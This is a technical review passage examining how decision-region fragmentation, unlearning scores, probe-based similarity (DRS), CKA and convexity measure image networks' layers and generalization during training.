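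Using area probably helps because stray grid points then count for little. The two coverage scores are almost identical. The three images in each triplet share a class, so the scores can differ only if that class has separate patches, and these evidently cover very little area.

Mouton and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, which is easier to interpret. It is 1 if a score ranks all pairs of networks correctly and −1 if it ranks them all wrongly. Over Tasks 6 to 9 it averaged 0.54 for fragmentation and 0.66 for foreign-class coverage. If there are no ties, this means fragmentation ranked about 77% of pairs correctly and foreign-class coverage about 83%.

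The results vary greatly between tasks, and no single measure is reliable across all of them. In Task 1, the rank correlation for fragmentation was −0.23, so more fragmented networks had a slight tendency toward smaller gaps. The figure of 3.25 in the table does not show this direction because mutual information ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. The constrained margin did very well in Task 1 but badly in Task 5, where fragmentation was the best of the six measures.

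Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much stronger results in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. They mostly counted fragments along straight lines between two random training images, using 200 points on each of 100 lines. They trained each architecture with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the average count and the generalization gap was 0.98 within each of three architectures and 0.93 across them. With nine architectures, correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. Counting in two to five dimensions instead of one made little difference.

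The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Li and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to both fewer fragments and better generalization, so fragmentation and generalization could correlate strongly just because the same settings affect both. The PGDL metric is designed to discount such shared influences, and by that metric fragmentation predicts generalization only modestly.

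Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the effect of the learning rate. They consider a network with one hidden layer of neurons that replace negative values with zero, trained by gradient descent to separate two classes. Along a line between two images, the output can change direction only where some neuron switches on or off. The number of fragments is therefore at most the number of neurons active at the first image, plus the number active at the second, plus two. More active neurons also make the loss more sharply curved as a function of the weights. But gradient descent with learning rate η tends to settle where this curvature is about 2/η, so a higher learning rate leaves room for fewer active neurons. The resulting limit on the average count is proportional to

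N / (r²η),

where N is the number of training images and r is the length of the shortest image vector.

This limit is far too loose to explain the measured counts. With 50,000 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a generous r² of 1,000, it is about 2,000 fragments per line, while the paper's CIFAR-10 networks averaged between 2 and 20. The theorem shows why a higher learning rate could reduce fragmentation, but not that it does so in a ResNet.

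The correlation also depends on the stage of training. For ResNet-18, it was −0.53 after 20 epochs, 0.35 after 60 and 0.98 after 100. Early in training, the gap probably reflects how well each network has fitted its training images, since a network that has barely fitted them has a small gap. Although the count separated good settings from bad ones at the end of training, it did not track the gap over time. After epoch 20, the average count stayed between 3.0 and 3.3, while the average gap rose from 11 to 32 percentage points.

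A gap of 32 points also means a test error of at least 32%, while Somepalli and colleagues' best ResNet-18 networks had less than 5%. Many of the networks in this series were therefore poor, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that the count could rank several good networks. When Li and colleagues added shifted and mirrored images to the training data, the correlation stayed high, but networks had better test accuracy than those with the same count trained without augmentation. Comparing the counts of two networks is therefore risky if only one was trained with augmentation.

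Measures of this kind often have such problems. Zhang and Louis (2025) show in *Position* that a small change in learning rate or a switch between versions of SGD can reverse the trend of some widely used measures while barely affecting the network's performance. They argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should check it for this fragility. Li and colleagues partly did this by repeating their experiment with three optimizers, and the correlations stayed between 0.78 and 0.99. But they computed each correlation only among networks trained with the same optimizer, which does not show whether the count can be used to compare networks trained with different ones.

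Counting fragments can miss some of a boundary's complexity, because a long, winding boundary can still divide a plane into just two pieces. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, instead estimate the size of the boundary. They sample random points, which need not lie in a plane, and test whether a small step, chosen using the gradient of the loss, changes the predicted class. The share of points where it does indicates how much boundary there is nearby.

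One study varied dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, and measured the resulting networks on three image datasets. Convolutional networks with less decision boundary were more accurate, but among fully connected networks the relationship changed from one dataset to another. These results support the idea that simpler boundaries go with better generalization, but only for architectures that suit the data.

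### Where does unlearning change a network?

The reproducibility score can also compare a network with an edited version of itself. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), Alon and Dar adapted it to machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some training images from a network. They argue that unlearning should ideally affect predictions near those images but not elsewhere in the input space. A single agreement score cannot show whether the changes are confined to those areas or scattered, so they split it into two scores.

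Each triplet contains one image to forget and two to keep. On plane j, let Nⱼ be the grid points within a distance δ of any forgotten image, and let Fⱼ be all the other grid points. If f₀ is the network before unlearning and f_u the network after it, the scores over m planes are

similarity far away = (1/m) Σⱼ |{x in Fⱼ : f₀(x) = f_u(x)}| / |Fⱼ|

change nearby = (1/m) Σⱼ |{x in Nⱼ : f₀(x) ≠ f_u(x)}| / |Nⱼ|.

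Suppose a plane has 2,500 grid points, 400 of them near a forgotten image. If unlearning changes the predicted class of 300 of those points and 105 of the others, the change nearby is 0.75 and the similarity far away is 0.95. The ordinary reproducibility score would be 0.84. It would be the same if the 405 changes were spread evenly over the plane.

Neither score is enough alone. A network that does not change has a perfect similarity of 1 but a change of 0, while one that assigns ten classes at random has a change of about 0.9 but a similarity of only 0.1.

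Alon and Dar used 300 planes and show results for δ = 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance equals changing every value by about 46 of 256 brightness levels. The "nearby" images therefore include some that look clearly different from the forgotten one.

The unlearning experiments used ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a fully connected network at many widths, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 to 1,000 images to be forgotten. Five unlearning methods were tuned separately for each width, because their usual settings suit standard-width networks and might put narrow ones at a disadvantage. A network was classed as overparameterized if its training error was below 0.1%, and underparameterized if it was above 10%.

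The ideal result depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the forgotten images gave the network a harmful bias, the network should stop predicting their labels, so both scores should be high. If the purpose is privacy, an attacker should not be able to tell the forgotten images from images the network never saw. A network can classify many unseen images correctly, so its predictions near the forgotten images need not change much. Alon and Dar therefore compare both scores here with those of a network of the same width retrained without the forgotten images.

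Overparameterized networks usually came closer to the ideal for both purposes. Unlearning could change their decision regions around the forgotten images while keeping most other regions intact. In narrow networks, it achieved less forgetting for the same loss in test accuracy. Some narrow networks did well on privacy, but mainly because they had never fitted the forgotten images closely and so had little to unlearn.

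L1-sparsity was an exception. It trains the network further on only the images to keep, with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. It failed to remove bias from overparameterized networks because its training did not push them away from the labels they had memorized. The other four methods, which use the forgotten images directly, did better. Width therefore makes local changes possible, but the unlearning method must still be designed to produce them.

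A retrained network is an imperfect standard for judging an unlearned one, because retraining can also shift boundaries that are far from the forgotten images, for reasons unrelated to forgetting, just as boundaries differ between two ordinary training runs. An unlearned network might preserve more of the original regions than a retrained one, and it would score worse for doing so.

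## What changes when the scores are taken at a layer?

An intermediate layer assigns no classes, so measuring its decision regions requires choosing a classifier and a plane to apply it to. Sharon and Dar keep the triplet plane in input space and fit a linear probe to the layer. Mouton and colleagues use a plane through the layer's representations and classify the points on it with the rest of the network. Both methods give a fragmentation score for layer L, but Sharon and Dar's score depends on the layers up to L, while Mouton and colleagues' score depends on the layers after it.

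### Planes of images and planes of representations

In Sharon and Dar's method, each grid point is an image. They label it with the class the probe at layer L predicts, then count fragments on the original flat grid of images.

Mouton and colleagues take the three images' representations at layer L and apply the rectangle formula to those vectors, which makes each grid point a list of activations. They feed each point into the next layer and record the network's final prediction, so they don't need a probe. If L is the input, this gives the ordinary fragmentation score.

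The two methods can give different results for the same network. In the earlier example of telling numbers near zero from numbers far from zero, we can use a line between the inputs −2 and 2 instead of a plane. In input space, this line passes through "far", "near" and "far" again, which makes three fragments. The straight line between the two inputs' representations, (0, 2) and (2, 0), stays inside the "far" region, which makes one fragment.

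| | Sharon and Dar | Mouton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The plane passes through | Three images | Three representations at layer L |
| What classifies the points | Layers up to L, then a linear probe | The layers after L |
| Extra training | One probe per layer and moment | None |
| If L is the input | A linear classifier on pixels | The whole network |
| If L is the last representation | The whole network with a new final step | The final linear step alone |

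As the last two rows show, the probe-based score covers more of the network at deeper layers, and the hidden-space score covers less. One score could therefore rise with depth while the other falls in the same network.

Results from planes of images depend on how the researcher trained the probe, while in planes of representations, many grid points are vectors that no image produces. Mouton and colleagues take representations after the ReLU, which never outputs negative values, but parts of the rectangle outside the triangle can have negative activations. A fragment there shows how the later layers would respond to inputs they never receive. The plane's size and grid spacing also change from layer to layer, whereas Sharon and Dar use the same grid for all layers.

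### A flat plane has at most one fragment per class

A linear probe's decision regions are convex in representation space because each one is an overlap of half-spaces, and a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A triplet plane is a flat rectangle, which is also convex. Any overlap of convex sets is convex, so the part of a decision region that lies in a triplet plane is a single piece.

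A triplet plane in representation space, classified by a linear probe, therefore has at most one fragment per class, or 10 fragments for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 200 for Tiny ImageNet. Tětková and colleagues (2025) prove in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that the regions are convex for a network's last linear step. The limit on fragments is a further inference that neither Sharon and Dar nor Mouton and colleagues make.

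Counting a linear probe's fragments on a flat plane of representations would be pointless, because the count would only equal the number of classes the plane crosses. A count above ten for CIFAR-10 would mean that the grid was too coarse.

The layers before the probe can bend a flat plane of images into a curved surface in representation space. This surface can leave a convex region and re-enter it, so the region appears as two fragments on the original plane. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski et al., 2025) describes the same effect for straight lines, which generally stop being straight as they pass through a ReLU network.

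If the layers up to L computed only an affine function (weighted sums plus constants), the plane would stay flat or collapse to a line or a point, and each class would again have at most one fragment. So if a class has two fragments, and the grid is fine enough to trust, those layers must have bent the plane.

A score below ten can still include the effects of bending, because few planes contain all ten classes. The better measure is the excess, which is the number of fragments minus the number of classes that appear on the plane. If planes average 4.5 fragments and three classes, 1.5 fragments per plane are due to bending. But an excess of zero does not show that the layers left the plane flat, because a surface can bend a great deal without crossing the same boundary twice, and a different probe on the same layer might give a different excess.

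Sharon and Dar use a ResNet-18 in which the non-linear steps come before the convolutions inside the blocks, and they describe no non-linear step before or directly after the first convolution. If their probe reads that convolution's output directly, it computes weighted sums of pixel values. Its fragmentation score is then only a count of classes, so it cannot show any increase in the layer's complexity.

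### How many fragments can bending create?

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a common kind of network, one built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is a neuron that outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network computes an affine function, so the input space divides into flat-sided pieces, each with its own affine function. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes how the boundaries between classes cut these pieces further, so that each decision region is a union of flat-sided parts.

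Suppose a triplet plane crosses P pieces and there are K classes. The layers up to the probe are affine within each piece, so each class has at most one fragment there. Over the whole plane,

number of fragments ≤ K × P.

This bound follows directly from the definitions, but it does not appear in either study of layer fragmentation. The near-and-far example has two classes and two pieces (the negative and the positive numbers), so the bound is four. The actual count is three because the two "near" parts meet at zero.

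The bound applies to ResNet-18 because its shortcuts, average pooling and normalization at inference are all affine. It does not apply to a ViT because self-attention multiplies activations by each other, which bends the plane smoothly instead of creasing it.

The bound is almost useless as a numerical limit. Each ReLU in a network's first layer can add one line across the plane, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. A layer with 64 filters at 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 ReLUs, enough for about 2.1 billion pieces, while a grid of 2,500 points can show at most 2,500 fragments.

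The bound is more useful for showing how the possible number of fragments changes with depth. In a plain chain of layers, each layer added before the probe can divide existing pieces but never merge them, so the limit on the probe-based score can rise but not fall. In Mouton and colleagues' method, the relevant pieces are those that the remaining layers create. Fewer layers remain at greater depth, and when only the final linear step is left, P is 1 and each class has at most one fragment.

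### Fragmentation in the hidden layers

Mouton and colleagues measured hidden-space fragmentation in their small CIFAR-10 networks, which have four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 400 neurons and an output layer. After each convolutional layer, fragmentation peaked near the interpolation threshold, as it did in input space. It was generally higher for the networks trained with 10% wrong labels. The average number of fragments fell steadily with depth and was lowest after the fourth convolutional layer.

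They take this to mean that fragmentation is spread unevenly through the network. A simpler explanation, based on the method, is that less of the network remains to bend the plane after each layer. Three more convolutional layers and the fully connected layer can still bend it after the first convolutional layer, but only the fully connected layer can after the fourth.

The fall in the count can also be explained by the shape of the surface that the later layers classify. When the network classifies a plane of images, the layers up to L turn the plane into a curved surface, which the later layers then classify. If the plane is instead taken in the representation space of layer L, the same later layers classify a flat rectangle through the same three representations. The two scores therefore differ only in the surface being classified. If flattening it removes most of the fragments, they depended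 on the bending in the earlier layers, or on the curved surface reaching parts of the space that the rectangle misses.

The choice of images may also contribute. All three images in each triplet belong to one class, and training tends to bring the representations of a class closer together in later layers. A plane through three nearby representations may not reach the other classes, however much the remaining layers could bend it. Repeating the measurement with images from three different classes would help separate this effect from that of having fewer layers left.

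Hidden-space fragmentation is also a weaker predictor of how well a network generalizes. Mouton and colleagues repeated their test on the PGDL benchmark with planes at the first and last hidden layers. The table gives the average Kendall's rank correlation with the generalization gap.

| Measure | Tasks | Input space | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 1–5 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
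| Fragmentation | 6–9 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Foreign-class coverage | 1–5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Foreign-class coverage | 6–9 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

On the final test tasks (6 to 9), fragmentation ranked about 58% of pairs of networks correctly at the first hidden layer and 62% at the last, compared with 77% in input space. Guessing would rank 50% correctly.

Mouton and colleagues suggest that the scores become less informative with depth because so few fragments are left to count. This fits three of the four rows but not plain fragmentation on the test tasks, which did slightly better at the last hidden layer than at the first. Two other causes seem likely. A hidden-space score leaves out the earlier layers, which also affect how well the network generalizes. Hidden-space planes also differ from network to network, unlike input-space planes, and this adds variation unrelated to generalization.

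Task 1 is an exception. Its rank correlation for fragmentation was −0.23 in input space and −0.31 at the first hidden layer, but 0.68 at the last. Mouton and colleagues call this peculiar and do not explain it. No layer is best for every group of networks, and picking the layer after seeing the generalization gaps would give misleadingly good results.

### Two ways to compare a layer with itself

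Decision-region similarity (DRS) compares one layer at two moments of training. Sharon and Dar fit a separate probe to the layer's representations at each moment. Let c_t(x) be the class that the probe for epoch t predicts when the grid point x has passed through the layers as they were at that epoch. With N planes and n grid points on each,

DRS(t, t′) = (number of grid points where c_t(x) = c_t′(x)) / (N·n).

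The planes have to be in input space for this comparison, because images stay fixed during training while the same vector of activations can represent different things at epoch 10 and epoch 1,000.

Sharon and Dar also use CKA, which needs neither a probe nor class labels. It takes four steps:

1. Run m images through both versions of the layer. Put the representations in two tables, F and G, with one row per image and one column per activation.
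2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. For every pair of images, compute the dot product of their rows in F, and do the same in G. This gives two m by m tables of similarities between images, K and M.
4. Compute how closely the two tables match:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²).

The result lies between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it is high when image pairs with a large dot product in one space also have a large one in the other. This is the linear version of CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity measure, which can give more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that one such version gave results similar to those of the linear version in most of their experiments.

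Rotations and reflections, which include any reordering of the neurons, do not affect CKA because they leave all dot products unchanged. Uniform rescaling has no effect because the formula's denominator cancels it, and subtracting the column averages removes any constant shift.

DRS and CKA can respond differently to other changes, as this artificial example shows. In the layers below, one activation depends on the class and the other on the background.

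| Image | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, light background | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Frog, dark background | (1, −0.1) | (0.1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Truck, light background | (−1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Truck, dark background | (−1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Layer B is layer A with the first activation divided by ten and the second multiplied by ten. This rescaling is invertible, so matching probes on the two layers have identical decision regions in input space and a DRS of 1, yet the two layers' CKA is only 0.02. Layer C has lost the class information, so no probe on it can separate frogs from trucks. But its CKA with layer B is above 0.999, because nearly all the variance in layer B comes from the background.

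*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a general form of the first result, showing that CKA can approach zero even when two layers support exactly the same function. Duplicating some activations can also change CKA, since this gives more weight to whatever they represent.

### Why CKA responds to stretching

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by stretching has a serious drawback. Suppose a layer has at least as many activations as there are images, as convolutional layers often do, and the images' representations are linearly independent. An invertible linear map can then turn the layer's table of representations into that of any other such layer of the same width. A measure that no invertible linear map affects must therefore give all of these layers the same score.

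DRS partly avoids the problem because it compares predictions at points that were not used to fit the probes. On a very wide layer, two probes may both fit every training image and still give different predictions between the images. But many probes would then fit them perfectly, so the score depends on which one training produces.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show more exactly how CKA relates to probes. Each image gets a target number, and a probe on each of the two layers fits the targets with a weighted sum of activations, with a penalty on the squared weights. In their version of the problem, the best weights for a layer are proportional to Fᵀz, where z is the list of targets. The two probes' outputs are then multiplied image by image and summed. This sum, averaged over random uncorrelated targets and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is exactly CKA.

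If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead of the weights, the same calculation gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by any invertible linear map. So CKA responds to stretching because it penalizes large weights, whereas an ideal probe can use weights of any size without penalty.

The other main difference is that DRS tests only the classification task the network was trained for, while CKA uses random targets. Almost none of these targets relate to classes such as frog or truck, so CKA gives no special weight to the features that separate the classes. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for one chosen task may also be useful when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. DRS does something similar, but it uses predicted classes instead of numerical outputs, mostly at points outside the dataset.

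| Change to a layer | Effect on DRS with ideal probes | Effect on CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or uniform rescaling | None | None |
| Uneven stretching | None | Can be large |
| Loss of a class difference with little variance | Can be large | Small |
| Loss of variation unrelated to the classes | Little or none | Can be large |
| Changes only at points between the images | Can be large | None |

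### Sample size and noise in CKA

The number of images also affects CKA. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work showing that with few samples and many dimensions, CKA is biased towards its maximum. A simple calculation shows how large the bias can be. If two layers each have p independent random activations and nothing in common, the standard formula gives a CKA of roughly

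p / (p + m)

for m images. With 512 activations and 512 images, the result is about 0.5 instead of 0. With 65,536 activations it is 0.99. The reason is that each image has a large dot product with itself in both tables, and with few images these diagonal entries dominate. Activations in real networks are strongly correlated, which makes the bias much smaller, and there are also corrected versions of the formula.

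For CIFAR-10, Sharon and Dar averaged CKA over four batches of 512 test images each, and they report that a larger set made no significant difference.

Noise can instead lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one has strong noise in activations that play no role in the task. If the shared part varies in k dimensions and there are m inputs, CKA can fall to the order of √(k/m), which is about 0.07 for k = 10 and m = 2,048. A well-fitted probe could give the noisy activations almost no weight, so the noise would affect DRS less.

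### What a brief fit changes

The table of effects assumes ideal probes, which Sharon and Dar do not use. They train each probe on all 50,000 training images for ten epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam rarely moves a weight by more than about the learning rate in one step. If each batch has 128 images, a common size, ten epochs take about 3,900 steps, so few weights would move by more than 0.4.

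In the earlier example of a stretched layer, the activation that separates the classes is 0.001 for frogs and −0.001 for trucks. Changing its weight by 0.4 changes the score by 0.0004, so a probe trained briefly would make little use of it. The probe's decision regions therefore depend on how large the activations are in each direction.

Uniformly rescaling or rotating a layer's activations can change the result of a brief Adam fit, although neither affects CKA. If all activations become ten times larger, the same movement of the weights changes the scores ten times as much, so the probe gets further in ten epochs. Kornblith and colleagues note that rotations don't affect ordinary gradient descent on a linear model, but Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on how the activations line up with the axes.

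Each of the 64 filters in ResNet-18's first convolution computes a weighted sum of the 27 values in a 3 by 3 patch of colour pixels. Those 64 sums are almost always enough to recover the patch, and so the whole image. An ideal probe that reads every activation before any non-linearity could therefore draw exactly the same boundaries as a linear classifier on pixels, whatever the filters are. Its decision regions would be the same throughout training, and DRS would always be 1.

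Sharon and Dar find changes in DRS at this layer and interpret them as changes in its task-specific features. If the probe reads the convolution directly, the changes must come from how the filters affect the probe's brief training, or from randomness in that training. They are still informative about the layer, because the network's later layers are also trained on its output by gradient descent, but they do not show that the classes have become more or less separable.

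Sharon and Dar acknowledge some randomness in the probes' training. One could measure it by fitting two probes with different starting weights to the same representations and computing the DRS between them. If that DRS were 0.9, a DRS of 0.9 between two epochs would not be evidence that the layer had changed.

The network's own later layers can also serve as the classifier, in place of a probe. *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (Ruan, Gai and Zhang, 2025) joins the early layers from one training epoch to the later layers from another, and measures how often the combined network gives the same answer as the full network from the epoch that supplied the later layers. One test on CIFAR-10 split a ResNet-20 after its second block and used the later layers from epoch 300. With early layers from epoch 150 or later, the combined network classified over 98% of the training images correctly.

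This is a much stricter comparison than DRS or CKA. If the early layers rotated all their representations between the two epochs, CKA would not change and a new ideal probe would do as well as before, but the old later layers would probably fail. However, Ruan and colleagues compare answers only on images from a dataset, so their consistency score does not measure what happens between those images.

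### Measuring convexity directly

Tětková and colleagues take a third approach and measure how convex the class regions are in a layer's representation space. They use two scores.

Euclidean convexity is measured by choosing two representations from the same class, placing evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and classifying each point. The score is the share of points assigned to that class, averaged over many pairs. If eight out of ten points are assigned to the class, that pair scores 0.8. This is close to a one-dimensional version of foreign-class coverage, since it depends on how much of the line lies outside the class, not on how many times the line crosses a boundary.

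A linear probe's regions are always convex, so if it assigns both ends of the line to the class, it also assigns every point between them to the class. The score would then be 1 at every layer. Measuring Euclidean convexity is therefore informative only if the classifier is non-linear, like the remaining layers of the network.

Graph convexity avoids the empty space between images. It connects each representation to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path through these connections between two images of the same class, and measures how much of the path stays in the class. A class that lies along a curve can score well, although a straight line between its ends would leave it. With equally common classes, the chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes. Tětková and colleagues correct for this with

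(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

when they compare results for different numbers of classes. With ten classes, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.5.

The two scores also differ in their invariances. Tětková and colleagues prove that an invertible affine map keeps a convex set convex, so stretching a layer does not affect Euclidean convexity as long as the classifier compensates for the stretch. Graph convexity depends on distances, and a stretch can change which images are neighbours. For this score, they prove only that uniform rescaling and distance-preserving maps leave it unchanged. Euclidean convexity therefore has the same invariance as an ideal probe, while graph convexity's invariances are closer to those of CKA.

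Tětková and colleagues found that convexity increased from layer to layer in models for images, text, audio, medical data and human activity. It was also higher after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The increase across layers agrees with the fall in hidden-space fragmentation that Mouton and colleagues found. Graph convexity uses labels but does not otherwise need a classifier, so having fewer layers left before the output cannot explain the increase. This suggests that later layers arrange each class more compactly.

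*Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, reports that the more convex the regions are after pretraining, the better a model learns a specialist task. The relationship is weak for individual image classes. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Tětková and colleagues found a correlation of 0.265 between a class's graph convexity in data2vec, a model pretrained without labels, and the model's accuracy on that class after fine-tuning. Convexity therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy between classes. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how closely their representations match human judgements.

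## What do layer scores show during training?

Nearly all the evidence on how layers' region scores change during training comes from one study. Sharon and Dar posted it in 2024 as *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?* and revised and retitled it in 2025. The first version is mainly about perfect fitting and double descent. The revision compares architectures and optimizers and includes fragmentation scores for individual layers.

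During training, layers tend to change in stages, which are easier to see in vision transformers than in ResNets. In some networks, the decision regions at deeper layers also become more fragmented while the network memorizes difficult images. Probe accuracy could have revealed only some of these changes.

### The experiment

Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 from random weights for up to 4,000 epochs. Most runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and some used SGD. Researchers usually lower the learning rate partway through training, which can change the layers abruptly. Sharon and Dar kept it constant in each run, which rules out this trivial cause of sudden changes.

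For DRS, they sampled the network at every epoch up to 300, every third epoch up to 900, and after that every fifth epoch for ResNet-18 or every tenth for the ViT. This gives about 810 sampled epochs for the ViT and 1,120 for ResNet-18. At each one, they trained a new probe for ten epochs on each layer under study. For a single layer of ResNet-18, that adds up to about 11,200 epochs of probe training, although an epoch takes much less compute for a probe than for the network.

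Every probe then labelled the same fixed set of triplet planes. Once these labels are stored, comparing any two epochs only requires counting matching labels.

### How to read a similarity map

A similarity map has training epochs along both axes. The colour at row t and column t′ shows how similar the layer at epoch t is to the same layer at epoch t′, by either DRS or CKA. Each row therefore takes one epoch as a reference and compares the whole of training with it. An artificial DRS map with only five epochs might look like this:

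| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The layer changed little from epoch 10 to 100 and from epoch 1,000 to 4,000. On a full map, each of these periods would appear as a light square on the diagonal. Sharon and Dar call these squares similarity blocks, and the boundary between two blocks marks a transition.

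In the row for epoch 0, similarity to the random start falls to 0.64 and then partly recovers to 0.86. A probe accuracy curve could not show this because it has only one value per epoch.

A score of 0.95 on a DRS map limits the differences between other pairs of epochs more tightly than the same score on a CKA map. Suppose epochs 1,000 and 4,000 each have a DRS of 0.95 with epoch 2,000. Each disagrees with epoch 2,000 on 5% of the grid points, so they can disagree with each other on at most 10%, and their DRS is at least 0.90. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between epochs 1,000 and 4,000 can be as large as the sum of their angles with epoch 2,000. If both CKA values with epoch 2,000 are 0.95, each angle is about 18 degrees, so the CKA between epochs 1,000 and 4,000 could be as low as 0.81.

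Sharon and Dar plot epochs on a logarithmic scale, so early training takes up most of the axis. If the axis runs from epoch 1 to epoch 4,000, the first 300 epochs take up 69% of its length and the last 3,000 take up 17%. A small square in the top right corner can therefore cover three quarters of training.

### Three phases of training

The revised study divides training into three phases:

1. In general learning, the network learns patterns that many images share, and its errors on training and test images fall together.
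2. In memorization, it fits the remaining training images, which are atypical of their class or have wrong labels.
3. In perfect fitting, it has no more images to fit, but its weights keep changing.

Sharon and Dar placed the boundaries between phases by hand. Perfect fitting has a numerical threshold, but general learning can gradually become memorization, so another researcher might place that boundary elsewhere.

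To follow memorization in datasets without added label noise, they tracked the training error on atypical images separately. For CIFAR-10, they selected these images by C-score, a published rating of how reliably networks classify an image left out of their training data. The appendix counts images with a score above 0.5 as atypical, but high scores normally belong to typical images, so they probably meant below 0.5. For SVHN, they used a related score and set its threshold to select the same proportion of images as in CIFAR-10, so they assumed the proportion of atypical images in SVHN rather than measuring it.

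The network's error curves are enough to identify all three phases. The similarity maps show whether a given layer changes when the phase does. Some layers might not, since a network could in principle memorize its last few images by adjusting only its final layers.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also report geometric phases. They found three in the pretraining of language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They defined these phases by how the variance of the representations is spread over dimensions, so the phases need not correspond to Sharon and Dar's. The three phases were not apparent from the language models' loss.

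### Why are the phases clearer in vision transformers?

In the ViT trained on CIFAR-10, a new similarity block begins around epoch 1,000, when the model starts to fit the training data perfectly. The transition appears throughout the network, so the layers seem to change together. It occurs with both clean labels and 20% label noise.

The pattern varies more across layers in ResNet-18. With clean labels, faint similarity blocks start near epoch 1,000 at only the fourth (last) network block and the output layer. With 20% label noise, similarity blocks are much easier to see, but their number and timing differ from layer to layer. Those at the first three network blocks are large and show no clear change at perfect fitting. The output layer has a small similarity block near the end of training that is very different from everything before it.

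Sharon and Dar attribute the contrast to implicit regularization, the tendency of an architecture or optimizer to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A simpler explanation is that the ViT has more to memorize. A network has to learn a training image more or less individually if it would misclassify that image without having trained on it. Based on the test accuracies that Somepalli and colleagues reported, a small ViT might have to memorize a quarter of its training images and ResNet-18 only a twentieth. Sharon and Dar's ViT is larger, so the exact proportions will differ.

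Their own results with label noise fit this explanation. When wrong labels force ResNet-18 to memorize many more images, its similarity blocks become clearer. Comparing a ViT and a ResNet with the same test accuracy could separate the two explanations. Training the ResNet on fewer images might be one way to match their accuracy.

Layers of a ViT do not always settle at the same time. *IRIS* (2026) measures how selectively units respond to edges at particular angles in checkpoints of a much larger ViT trained to match images with captions. The early layers acquired this selectivity very early in training, while the later layers kept gradually losing it. This does not contradict Sharon and Dar's result, because it concerns only one property of a layer in a network trained on a different task. But their result may not extend beyond small datasets that a network can fit perfectly.

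Probe accuracy could have shown part of the ViT result, because a bend in every layer's accuracy curve at about epoch 1,000 would also suggest a shared transition. But probe accuracy on the training images may already be close to 100% at the deeper layers by then, and it would not show any further movement of the boundaries between images.

The phases were also clearer with SGD than with Adam, but Adam used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the main SGD runs used 0.001 without momentum. Sharon and Dar also tried SGD at 0.0001 with the usual momentum of 0.9. Momentum makes each step follow a running sum of recent gradients, so these steps are about the same overall size as those at 0.001 without it. One further run used a higher rate, which their summary table gives as 0.01 and the figure caption as 0.1. Without several learning rates for each optimizer on the same data, it is hard to tell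 how much of the contrast is due to the optimizer.

Sharon and Dar compared Adam and SGD directly by computing the CKA between every epoch of an Adam run and every epoch of an SGD run, but found the resulting maps hard to interpret. Their conclusion therefore depends on judging by eye which of two separate maps has clearer similarity blocks.

A simple number could replace this judgement. In the artificial map above, the average similarity is 0.935 within the two blocks, leaving out the diagonal, and 0.69 between them. The difference, about 0.25, measures how distinct the blocks are. If block boundaries were fixed in advance from the error curves, this number would make the claims about architectures and optimizers easier to test.

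### Double descent and the deeper layers

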